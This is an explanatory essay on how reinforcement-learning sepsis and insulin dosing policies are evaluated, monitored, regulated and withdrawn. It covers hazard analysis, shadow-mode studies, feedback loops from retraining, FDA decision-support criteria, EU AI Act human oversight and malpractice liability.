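Safety engineers begin by listing the ways a system could cause harm, a step called hazard analysis. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician. Nobody knows the best doses for sepsis, but some doses are clearly wrong for certain patients. The team used expert opinion and earlier research to define four such hazards, then counted how often the clinicians in the Boston records had made each mistake.

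Two of the hazards involve central venous pressure, the pressure in a large vein near the heart, which roughly indicates whether a patient has too little or too much fluid. All pressures are in millimetres of mercury.

| Hazard | Time points at risk | Clinicians made the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55, but no vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
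| Blood pressure above 95, but the maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Blood pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less, but no fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| Blood pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more and over 10 litres of fluid retained, but the maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Clinicians made at least one of these mistakes at 21,489 of the 984,269 time points (2.2%). The AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079, or 6.6% fewer. It did better than clinicians on three of the hazards. The difference on the third hazard in the table, which was rare, was not statistically significant.

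The comparison is probably unfair to the doctors, because it counts as mistakes some decisions they may have made for good reason. Nearly three-quarters of their mistakes were untreated low blood pressure, which Festor and colleagues found was more common in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate. They suggest that doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Other patients were probably dying and on comfort care, since the team's attempt to exclude them was imperfect. Doctors may also keep blood pressure high on purpose, such as to maintain blood flow after a bleed around the brain.

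### Penalties and hard limits

The team then changed the reward to subtract 30 points whenever a recorded decision matched one of the four hazards, and recomputed the policy. They chose the figure of 30 by trial and error. The new policy would have made the mistakes at 18,929 time points, 11.9% fewer than clinicians and 5.7% fewer than the original policy. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps because it now treated some of the low blood pressure that the original had left untreated.

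Most of the dangerous recommendations therefore remained. A penalty makes a choice less attractive but doesn't forbid it. If the model predicts a total reward of 70 for leaving a patient's low blood pressure untreated and 35 for giving a small dose of vasopressor, the policy will still choose no treatment after a penalty of 30, because its score only falls to 40. Grouping patients into states may add to the problem, because a patient with a blood pressure of 50 may get a recommendation that suits the others in the group, whose pressure is 65.

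In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review of what should justify trust in such policies, Zhao (2026) warns against expressing absolute limits only as large negative rewards, because the software can trade them off against other gains. A separate rule avoids this by checking each recommendation against the list of hazards and withholding any that match. The rule restricts only the software, so a doctor can still keep a patient's blood pressure high after a brain bleed.

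Festor and colleagues report that the penalty lowered the policy's estimated value only slightly, from 99.5 to 90. The estimate for clinicians was 0. If they kept the AI Clinician's original scoring, a value of 99.5 would mean that only about one patient in 400 dies. Nobody could achieve that by adjusting fluids and vasopressors, so these estimates are weak evidence that the safer policy is still a good one.

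### What a list of hazards leaves out

None of the four checks would have stopped a recommendation that was probably bad for the heart bypass patient. For her state, the policy recommended 212 millilitres of fluid an hour, below the 240 that counts as the maximum dose, and the vasopressor dose was also below the maximum.

Festor and colleagues name other hazards that a finished system should cover, such as giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure or fluid on the lungs. But even a long list can include only hazards that someone has thought of and that the data can reveal. The list also needs cut-offs, such as one that flags a patient with a blood pressure of 54 mmHg but not one at 56, although there is no agreed pressure below which a patient is in danger. Such a check would miss doses that are slightly too low every hour for three days. It would also miss a dose that suits the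 recorded numbers when those numbers are wrong, for example because a loose sensor reports a normal blood pressure.

A policy can also be checked mathematically. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a tool that calculates exact probabilities within a model of the disease instead of estimating them from samples. The model was a public benchmark with 716 patient states, built from about 17,000 patients in the same Boston database. In this model, 87.5% of patients survive under the best possible policy and 63.3% under the worst. Gross trained a policy that reached the maximum, then tested which measurements its choices depended on. In 93.4% of the states, the most important measurement was how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. The policy may therefore have learned to continue or adjust the last dose with little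 regard to the patient's condition, which could fail in a hospital with different habits. This problem could not have been detected from the survival rate alone. But the calculations are exact only for the model, so they carry over any errors in its transition probabilities, and Gross says the results should not guide clinical practice.

### The AI Clinician's live tests

A policy that passes these checks may still fail on a ward, where test results arrive late and monitors lose their connection. Few systems reach a ward, and researchers worldwide had published only 86 randomised evaluations of machine learning in real clinical settings up to 2024, according to the University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026).

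A hospital can begin in *shadow mode*, running the software on live patient data without showing its output to the treating clinicians. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) describes a protocol for such a study in four intensive care units run by two NHS trusts. According to MedPath's copy of the registry entry, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, doctors who are not treating the patient say which doses they would give, see the software's doses, and then say again what they would give. They also rate the software's doses on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The researchers also planned to record missing data, delays and crashes.

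The study began in March 2022 with a target of 15 participants and was due to finish in August 2024. In the last update, from October 2023, one trust was recruiting and the other had not started. Syfrah's copy of the entry now lists the status as "unknown", which the registry uses when a study has passed its planned end without a recent update. MedPath's copy lists it as "recruiting", probably because that copy is older.

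A second study was to put the software on bedside computers. Syfrah (2023) gives a target of 64 participants and a planned run from February to June 2023. Doctors would see the recommended doses and say whether they would change their prescription because of them, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give those doses. The entry lists the study's status as "unknown" and was last updated on the day the study was due to start, so it doesn't confirm that any patient took part.

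Neither entry contains results, and the team doesn't appear to have published any. Micocci, Kettley-linsell and colleagues' *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* reports the team's interviews with nine intensive care clinicians and nurses, but interviews can't show how the software performs on live data. The missing results don't mean that the software failed, since studies also stall because of funding, staffing or problems with hospital computers.

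The results of the shadow-mode study would matter because its registry entry estimates that the AI Clinician could cut mortality by 10% in relative terms and save over 1,000 lives a year in the United Kingdom. The entry cites the finding that mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched the policy's, but this pattern can appear even if the drug is useless.

Even a completed shadow-mode study could not test that estimate, because no patient receives the recommended treatment. It can show whether the software gets its data on time and how often doctors find its doses unreasonable, but ruling out rare mistakes takes many cases. If reviewers examine *n* independent recommendations and find none unsafe, the true rate of unsafe recommendations could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 recommendations without a problem, one in 100 could still be unsafe. Hourly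 recommendations for the same patient are not independent, so 300 from 15 patients would provide less reassurance.

### An insulin policy tried on patients

Policies for insulin have progressed further. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang and colleagues (2023) computed a policy for adjusting insulin doses in hospital patients. They compared its doses with those of junior and intermediate-level physicians, had reviewers assess both without knowing the source, and only then treated 16 patients with the system's help. Average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. No patient had severe low blood sugar or the dangerous combination of high blood sugar and ketosis.

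This was a feasibility trial with no comparison group. Hospital patients tend to improve when someone regularly adjusts their insulin doses, so the fall in glucose doesn't show that the policy did better than doctors would have. None of the 16 patients had a severe episode, but the true risk could still be as high as 17%.

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, report a larger, randomised trial of an AI system for the same task. This work may not be a successor to Wang and colleagues', because the trial took place before they published their results and it isn't clear that the system uses reinforcement learning. According to epocrates' *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* (2025), the researchers assigned 149 adults in three centres to the system or to senior endocrinologists. The system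 was *noninferior*: its results were not worse than the specialists' by more than a margin set in advance. However, the patients used it for only five days and had relatively well-controlled diabetes, according to EMJ's *Is AI Safe and Effective in T2D Insulin Titration?*

Insulin is a much easier case than sepsis. Staff measure blood glucose several times a day, they know the target range, and a dose takes effect within hours, so they would notice a bad policy quickly. In sepsis, the AI Clinician's reward arrives after 90 days, and doctors don't agree on the right dose.

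### Six stages of evidence

Zhao arranges the evidence for a policy as a ladder with six rungs. The table gives an example of each rung for a sepsis policy.

| Rung | Question | Example for sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the model describe the real decision? | Doctors check the states, doses and reward |
| Identification | Can old records support the comparison? | Researchers look for missing reasons for treatment and for doses that few patients received |
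| Estimation | Does the policy seem to improve results? | Several estimates, compared with doctors and with simple rules |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Other rewards, hospitals and patient groups |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in daily work? | Shadow mode, then limited advice, then a controlled trial |
| Lifecycle | Does it go on helping? | The hospital monitors doses, outcomes and overrides |

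A high score on one rung doesn't make up for a gap on a lower one. The AI Clinician has a high estimated value, but critics have questioned whether the records can support the comparison with doctors. The vasopressin rule has stronger evidence on the first four rungs but no prospective trial. The insulin policy has reached the fifth rung, with 16 patients.

Zhao also asks researchers to treat the doctor and the software as one system. Doctors accept, change, delay or ignore recommendations, so the treatment patients receive may only loosely resemble the original policy. A study should therefore report how the software presented its advice, when doctors could override it, how quickly they responded and how the researchers analysed the overrides. It should also report whether the advice changed what doctors wrote in the record or what later versions of the policy will learn from. Zhao suggests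 recording all this on an "evidence card", which would also list the highest rung the policy has reached, who is responsible for approving it and the conditions for withdrawing it.

The ladder is one researcher's synthesis of earlier work. It contains no numerical thresholds, and nobody has yet tested whether hospitals that follow it avoid more harm. It is useful in practice because it makes missing evidence easy to see. For example, a card that listed "shadow mode, no results" would stop readers from mistaking an estimated benefit for a clinical one.

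### How advice confirms itself

The trial of the larger insulin system points to a problem with retraining at the last stage. *AI Tool Matches Senior Endocrinologists in Insulin Titration Accuracy* (Baranwal, 2025) reports that doctors adopted the system's recommendations in 99% of cases. If a hospital used the system that way every day, nearly all its new insulin records would contain the system's own doses. Developers who retrained the system on those records would mostly be training it to reproduce its own recommendations.

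Suppose 70% of doctors choose treatment A and 30% choose B. Software trained by imitation learning sends a deviation alert to everyone who chooses B, and half of them switch, so only 15% of patients in the next set of records get B. If the hospital retrains the software on the new records each year and doctors respond in the same way, the share falls to 7.5% and then to 3.75%. If a cautious alert rule required a treatment to have at least a 5% share, the software could no longer recommend B, even if it were the better treatment. Meanwhile, the software's accuracy in predicting doctors' choices has risen from 70% to 96%, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the software.

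Learning from outcomes can go wrong in a more surprising way. In the earlier example, a rule based on outcomes wrongly recommends B, which looks better only because doctors give it mostly to mild cases and the records don't contain severity. Suppose the hospital now sends alerts that recommend B. Doctors follow them for every mild case, where the choice seems to matter little, and override them for the severe cases they would have treated with A. The table shows 1,000 patients before the alerts and 1,000 after, in the same proportions as before:

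| | Before the alerts | After the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on A | 200 mild, 500 severe | 500 severe |
| Survived on A | 560 of 700 (80%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |
| Patients on B | 250 mild, 50 severe | 450 mild, 50 severe |
| Survived on B | 270 of 300 (90%) | 462 of 500 (92%) |
| Apparent advantage of B | 10 points | 20 points |
| Total survivors | 830 | 822 |

Eight more patients die, yet the apparent advantage of B, the wrong treatment, doubles. The doctors were right to override the policy, but their overrides left only severe cases on A, which made the records more misleading. A policy retrained on the new data would recommend B with more confidence.

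In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this kind of loop by repeatedly retraining a model on records its own predictions had influenced. When the simulated clinicians trusted the model completely, its false alarms increased with each update. Real clinicians rarely trust software that much, so this result is a worst case.

Checking a model's accuracy after it is introduced may not reveal the harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients while still distinguishing well between those who live and those who die. Suppose doctors treat a group of patients less because a model predicts that they will probably die. If more of them die as a result, the prediction will look right.

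A useful model can also look inaccurate because doctors act on its predictions. If it predicts that 40% of a group will die and doctors use the warning to save some of them, perhaps only 25% will die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model whose predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after its introduction has changed nothing, and so was no use for making decisions. Their results concern models that predict outcomes, but a treatment policy relies on similar predictions, so a hospital that judged a policy by the accuracy of its predictions alone could keep a harmful version and discard a helpful one.

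### Why overrides are poor training data

Each override records a case where a doctor thought the software was wrong, and developers can use these cases to correct it. But doctors override only the mistakes they notice, so developers who learn only from overrides will leave subtle mistakes unfixed.

Many overrides also stop safe recommendations. In the earlier calculation based on the Imperial simulation, software that learned to avoid everything doctors had stopped would lose 284 safe recommendations to remove 17 unsafe ones. It would also treat the three unsafe recommendations that doctors let through as approved.

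When a doctor overrides a recommendation, the patient's outcome doesn't show whether the doctor was right, because only the doctor's treatment was given. A patient who recovers might also have recovered on the recommended dose. Doctors often override a recommendation because of something missing from the model's data. Unless someone records that reason, the model can't learn why a doctor overrode the recommendation for one patient but not for another with the same measurements.

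Overrides are more useful for finding what the model lacks. If doctors keep rejecting advice to give fluid to patients who have just had heart surgery, developers can add surgery to the patient's state or stop the software from giving advice after an operation. Someone has to read the doctors' reasons and decide what to change, instead of feeding the overrides straight into the next round of training.

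### Keeping a record of care without advice

To break the loop, a hospital first has to know which decisions the software influenced, which it can track by logging every recommendation in the same detail as an override. Developers can then leave out those decisions and learn usual practice from what doctors planned before they saw the advice. But the log can't correct for reasons that nobody recorded, so it wouldn't have exposed the mistake about treatment B.

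A stronger remedy is to withhold the advice from some patients at random. The software still computes its recommendation for them and logs it, as the kidney alert did for the usual-care group. Suppose the hospital in the example had sent alerts for 1,000 patients and stayed silent for another 1,000:

Extra patients on B because of the alerts: 500 − 300 = 200

Fewer survivors with the alerts: 830 − 822 = 8

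Effect of B on the patients whose treatment changed: −8 ÷ 200 = −4 percentage points

This is the right answer, since 100% of mild cases survive on A and 96% on B. The ordinary records made B look 20 points better. The random choice works as an instrument as long as the alert changes nothing else, such as how closely staff watch the patient.

The example uses exact averages, but real results vary by chance. The hospital would need about 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 83.0% to 82.2%. One hospital could take decades to reach that number, but several hospitals could combine their survival results. A single hospital could learn much sooner how the alerts change treatment.

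Doctors may also apply what they learned from earlier advice to patients for whom the software gives none, as clinicians at Penda Health apparently did with its warnings. A hospital can reduce this effect by switching the advice off for randomly chosen doctors or whole wards. It then needs more patients for the comparison, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar results. Alternating months with and without advice is simpler, but doctors will remember last month's recommendations, and winter patients differ from summer ones.

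Until someone has shown that the advice helps, patients in the silent group, who are treated without it, are not clearly worse off, even if the hospital believes in it. In the two non-teaching hospitals of the kidney trial, more patients died in the group with the alert than in the group without it. The hospital can shrink the silent group as the evidence improves, but if it removes the group altogether, it loses its best means of noticing that the policy has stopped working.

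Expert review can find problems sooner. Each month, a few specialists could examine a random sample of cases where doctors and the policy agreed or disagreed, again without knowing the outcomes at first. One dangerous recommendation may justify adding an entry to the list of hazards. However, the specialists' judgement is most reliable for clear mistakes and least reliable for the disputed doses that a policy is supposed to improve.

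### When to withdraw a policy

A hospital should decide in advance what would make it switch the software off. After a year of use, staff will have grown used to the advice, and somebody will usually be able to explain away a bad month. Zhao wants major changes in patients, practice or data to trigger a review, a return to an earlier version or a new prospective test, but leaves the details to each hospital. Rules for a sepsis policy might look like this:

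| What the hospital sees | What it does |
|---|---|
| The software shows a dose on the list of hazards | Switches off the advice the same day and finds out why the block failed |
| Blood pressure or lactate data are missing or late for many patients | Withholds advice for those patients and repairs the connection |
| The share of patients for whom the policy recommends a vasopressor doubles within a month | Returns to shadow mode until someone explains the change |
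| New guidelines or trial results contradict the policy | Withdraws the affected advice and reviews the policy |
| More deaths with advice than without it, beyond a limit set in advance | Stops the advice and asks outside experts to examine the data |

The limit for deaths needs particular care. Suppose a hospital tests each month's deaths separately and stops the software whenever the difference between the groups reaches the usual 5% significance level. Even if the software has no effect on deaths, the chance of stopping it within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Clinical trials avoid this by using stricter limits for early and repeated checks. But a strict limit also lets real harm continue longer, so the hospital also needs the faster signals in the other rows.

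The override rate can also give an early signal, but a rise or fall can have different causes. If the rate jumps from 40% to 70% in a week, a software update may have broken the advice, or a new group of junior doctors may have arrived. If it falls from 40% to 5% over a year, the advice may have improved, or doctors may have stopped checking it. Reviewers have to read a sample of cases to find out which explanation is right.

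Switching the software off is safe only if doctors can still manage without it. If a ward has relied on recommended doses for years, its junior doctors may rarely have chosen a dose themselves. Regular periods without the software's advice keep doctors in practice at choosing doses and let the hospital test its fallback before an emergency.

Retraining also creates a new policy, even if the software keeps its name. A version computed from this year's records may recommend different doses for thousands of patients, and the tests of the old version don't cover those changes. The hospital can list every patient state where the recommendation has changed, check the new doses against the hazards, and run the new version in shadow mode beside the old one. If the changes are large, the new version needs another prospective comparison before doctors see its advice.

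## Who answers for following or overriding the advice?

Even a well-tested policy will sometimes give advice that harms a patient, and doctors will sometimes override advice that would have helped. Regulators decide which software a company must submit for review before selling it, and courts decide who pays for an injury. Both decisions depend heavily on whether the doctor could judge the advice independently.

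### When US law treats an alert as a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. This guidance replaced a 2022 version on 6 January 2026, and the agency reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. It isn't legally binding, but it shows developers which software the agency intends to regulate.

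Software must meet all four criteria to fall outside the device rules. The last column shows how they apply to an alert displaying the AI Clinician's recommended doses for a patient in septic shock.

| Criterion | What the software must do | Sepsis dosing alert |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Avoid analysing medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements | Probably fails, because it uses repeated heart rate and blood pressure readings |
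| Medical information | Work from information such as single test results, diagnoses and guidelines | Probably fails for the same reason, although its laboratory results would qualify |
| Recommendations | Give a clinician options without directing the decision | Fails if it shows a single pair of doses |
| Independent review | Let the clinician check the basis and not rely mainly on the software | Fails in an emergency |

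Two FDA examples show where the agency draws the line on repeated measurements. Software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to warn of a patient's decline is a device, but software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids can be exempt. The AI Clinician also recommends fluids, but it uses readings that staff take many times a day. The FDA acknowledges that there is a range between a single measurement and continuous monitoring, so a policy that used only a few readings a day would be harder to classify.

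The FDA's 2022 guidance required software to offer more than one option, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley. In 2026 the agency said it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This would rarely help a sepsis policy, because several doses are usually defensible. A set-valued policy, which lists every treatment with a similar predicted result, would fit the criterion better than one that names a single dose.

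Time pressure is a bigger obstacle. The agency does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the independent-review criterion, because the clinician probably won't have time to examine the reasons for the advice. Its list of devices includes sepsis alarms and something very close to a treatment alert, software that estimates the risk of poisoning by the heart drug digoxin and indicates an antidote for patients at high risk.

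An alert used in intensive care isn't automatically a device, however. In the transcript of a public briefing in March, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that it depends on whether the clinician has enough time to consider the basis for the advice. He added that even software warning of harm within 24 hours doesn't necessarily fail this test. A policy that advises each morning whether to give a diuretic might therefore pass it, while an hourly vasopressor policy probably wouldn't.

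Even with enough time, the doctor needs information to check the recommendation. The guidance recommends a plain-language account of how developers built and tested the software, which patients the data came from, and which of this patient's measurements are missing. In one of its examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The software counts as a device, even though the decision isn't urgent, because the clinician can't see which inputs it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables led to the recommendation.

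The AI Clinician would not easily meet this requirement, because its developers could describe the data and the general method but not why it recommended a particular treatment for an individual patient. Showing how many similar patients had received the recommended doses would help.

If the alert is a device, the developer may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. By contrast, the guidance lists drug interaction warnings, most of which doctors override, among the functions that can be exempt.

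#### Objections to the FDA's approach

Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions that Congress never wrote into the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). For example, the four criteria in the statute don't mention time pressure. The agency replies that a clinician without time to review the reasons can't review them independently, which seems a fair reading of the statute.

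Cooley also points out that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision support in general. The newer experiments described earlier don't settle the matter, because they didn't test the agency's specific claim that urgency makes the bias worse.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

US law uses independent review to decide whether software needs regulating at all. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of software that it has already classed as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

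- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is working badly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely

A deviation alert with a dismiss button formally satisfies the fourth item, but a hard stop that doctors cannot override would be hard to reconcile with it. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. A doctor can therefore act on a sepsis policy's advice without a colleague's agreement, even though asking a colleague was part of what protected patients in the Imperial simulation.

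Hospitals also have a duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital may struggle to show that it provided the necessary support if it assigns oversight to a junior doctor who covers three wards at night and has no senior colleague to call.

The duty on automation bias requires developers to enable doctors to remain aware of the bias, but awareness doesn't necessarily prevent mistakes, as the earlier trial of physicians with AI training suggests. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the rule focuses on developers and neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. It also examines how hard the duty is to enforce. An inspector can easily verify that a warning appears on the screen, but would find it much harder to establish whether doctors on a busy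 ward can resist advice to give a wrong dose.

#### When the rules apply to medical software

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports, and it postponed them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
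|---|---|
| Systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a law firm's account of the political agreement behind the Omnibus, says this covers the vast majority of medical devices that use AI. A sepsis dosing policy would almost certainly be among them, so the high-risk rules would apply to it from 2 August 2028. Until then, it must still comply with the ordinary device rules.

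Manufacturers wanted medical devices to follow device law alone, but the EU kept them under the AI Act as well. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does let the Commission limit particular duties where device law already gives equal protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. A developer planning for 2028 therefore can't be sure that Article 14 will apply in its present form.

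### Liability for following and for overriding

Neither the FDA's criteria nor Article 14 settles who compensates an injured patient. In the United States, that depends mostly on state malpractice law. The patient generally has to prove that the doctor's care fell below what a reasonably competent doctor would have provided, and that this caused the injury.

Under this test, neither following the software nor overriding it is enough to decide whether a doctor was at fault. Suppose the heart bypass patient's doctors had followed the AI Clinician and she had developed fluid on the lungs. They would have given a large volume of fluid to a patient who was recovering well, and the software's recommendation would not have made that competent care. A doctor who overrides advice to start vasopressin early is in a stronger position. Guidelines leave the timing open and no trial has shown that the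 rule saves lives, so many competent doctors would do the same.

The legal position could change if trials proved the rule right and hospitals adopted it, because overriding it without a reason would then look like a departure from good care. Until then, the test favours usual treatment, which gives doctors a legal reason to reject the advice that differs most from it.

Proving that the decision caused the injury is often harder. Courts usually ask whether the patient would, more likely than not, have avoided the injury without the mistake. The table shows 100 patients for each kind of mistake, assuming that the mistake saves nobody who would otherwise have died.

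| Mistake | Survivors without it | Survivors with it | Share of deaths it caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows a slightly wrong dose | 85 | 80 | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Doctor overrides a slightly better dose | 85 | 80 | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Doctor follows an extreme overdose | 85 | 40 | 45 of 60 (75%) |

Only the families of the overdosed patients could show from these figures that the mistake probably caused the death. Some states also compensate patients for a lost chance of survival, which would help the other families. But in states that apply only the ordinary test, a policy that gives a slightly wrong dose to 1,000 patients could cause 50 deaths without any family being able to prove its case from the statistics. Lawsuits against individual doctors are therefore a poor safeguard against the small, repeated errors that a learned policy can make.

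The hospital may also be liable, either for its employees' negligence or for its own decisions, such as installing a policy without testing it in shadow mode. A patient might sue the developer over a defect in the software. These claims suit a repeated error better than a claim against a doctor does, because the evidence would come from many patients rather than from one doctor's judgement in a single case.

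### What mock jurors think

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied experimentally how ordinary people would judge such cases. They gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the physician either accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed.

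When the system recommended standard treatment, participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual treatment, they did not judge the physician less harshly for rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment. Participants thus seemed more tolerant of following unusual advice than malpractice law's emphasis on usual practice would suggest.

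In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, participants read about a radiologist who was being sued for overlooking a brain bleed or lung cancer. They sided with the patient more often when an AI system had found the abnormality than when the AI had also missed it. Telling them how often the system raised false alarms made them more lenient toward the radiologist, most clearly in the brain bleed case.

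The radiologist is in a similar position to a doctor who overrides a deviation alert, because in both cases the software records that it warned them. Jurors would see the one alert that turned out to be right and would learn about the others only if someone told them. In the earlier example, 49 of 65 alerts were false, so a doctor had more reason to dismiss one than the single case suggests. The hospital's figures on false alerts could therefore matter to the defence, as could a specific reason for the override that the doctor wrote down at the time.

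These experiments isolate the effect of one fact well because participants were randomly assigned the story they read. They are much less useful for predicting verdicts. Participants read a short summary and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides, get instructions from a judge and argue with one another. Most malpractice claims also end before a jury decides them, though lay opinion may still affect settlements through lawyers' expectations of how jurors would react.

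Both experiments focused on the physician's liability, so they don't show how jurors would divide the blame if the hospital and the developer were also defendants. A missed brain bleed is visible on the scan afterwards, but experts may still disagree about whether a sepsis dose was correct, even after the patient has died.

### Does human review put responsibility in the right place?

Supporters of human review argue that the doctor is best able to judge the advice. Doctors can examine the patient, ask what the patient wants and notice facts that the records omit, as the bypass patient's doctors did. If software relieved them of responsibility, they would have less reason to make these checks. The legal tests rest on this view. The FDA's exemption assumes that clinicians rely on their own judgement, Article 14 gives them the power to disregard the output, and malpractice law holds them to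 the standard of a competent doctor.

Opponents reply that the doctor often can't check the advice and gets the blame anyway. In Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, Sri Adusumalli, a cardiologist and senior official at Penn Medicine, says people are "terrible at vigilance" over algorithms. He considers relying on them as the main protection unsustainable and says there aren't enough of them. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, an expert named Walter warns against treating oversight as a "panacea", partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result.

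The FDA's test partly answers this objection. If a doctor lacks the time or information to review the advice, the software loses its exemption and the agency can examine it. But this doesn't automatically reduce the doctor's liability. A doctor who follows a cleared device's bad advice still has to show that the decision was reasonable, even though the device needed clearance because doctors couldn't be expected to check its advice. A court could take the time pressure into account, but the FDA's criteria don't require it to.

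Article 14 comes closer to dealing with the problem because it requires oversight to be effective. An override button that nobody has time to use would arguably fall short. But much depends on how strictly regulators read the word "effectively", and they have not yet applied it to medical devices.

Ben Green, a critic of policies that rely on human oversight, has proposed moving responsibility from individuals to institutions. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an institution would have to justify and evaluate a system before using it, and the decision would go through democratic review. A hospital could meet the first requirement by publishing its reasons and test results. Democratic review of every dosing policy seems less practical, although a public regulator does some of the same work.

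Who should be held responsible depends on the kind of mistake. It is reasonable to hold a doctor responsible for giving a tenfold overdose, but not for failing to notice that doses are slightly too low for one group of patients. The hospital and the developer can look for that pattern in the records of hundreds of patients, so they should answer for failing to look. If the doctor were responsible for both kinds of mistake, the hospital and the developer would have little reason to check the records.
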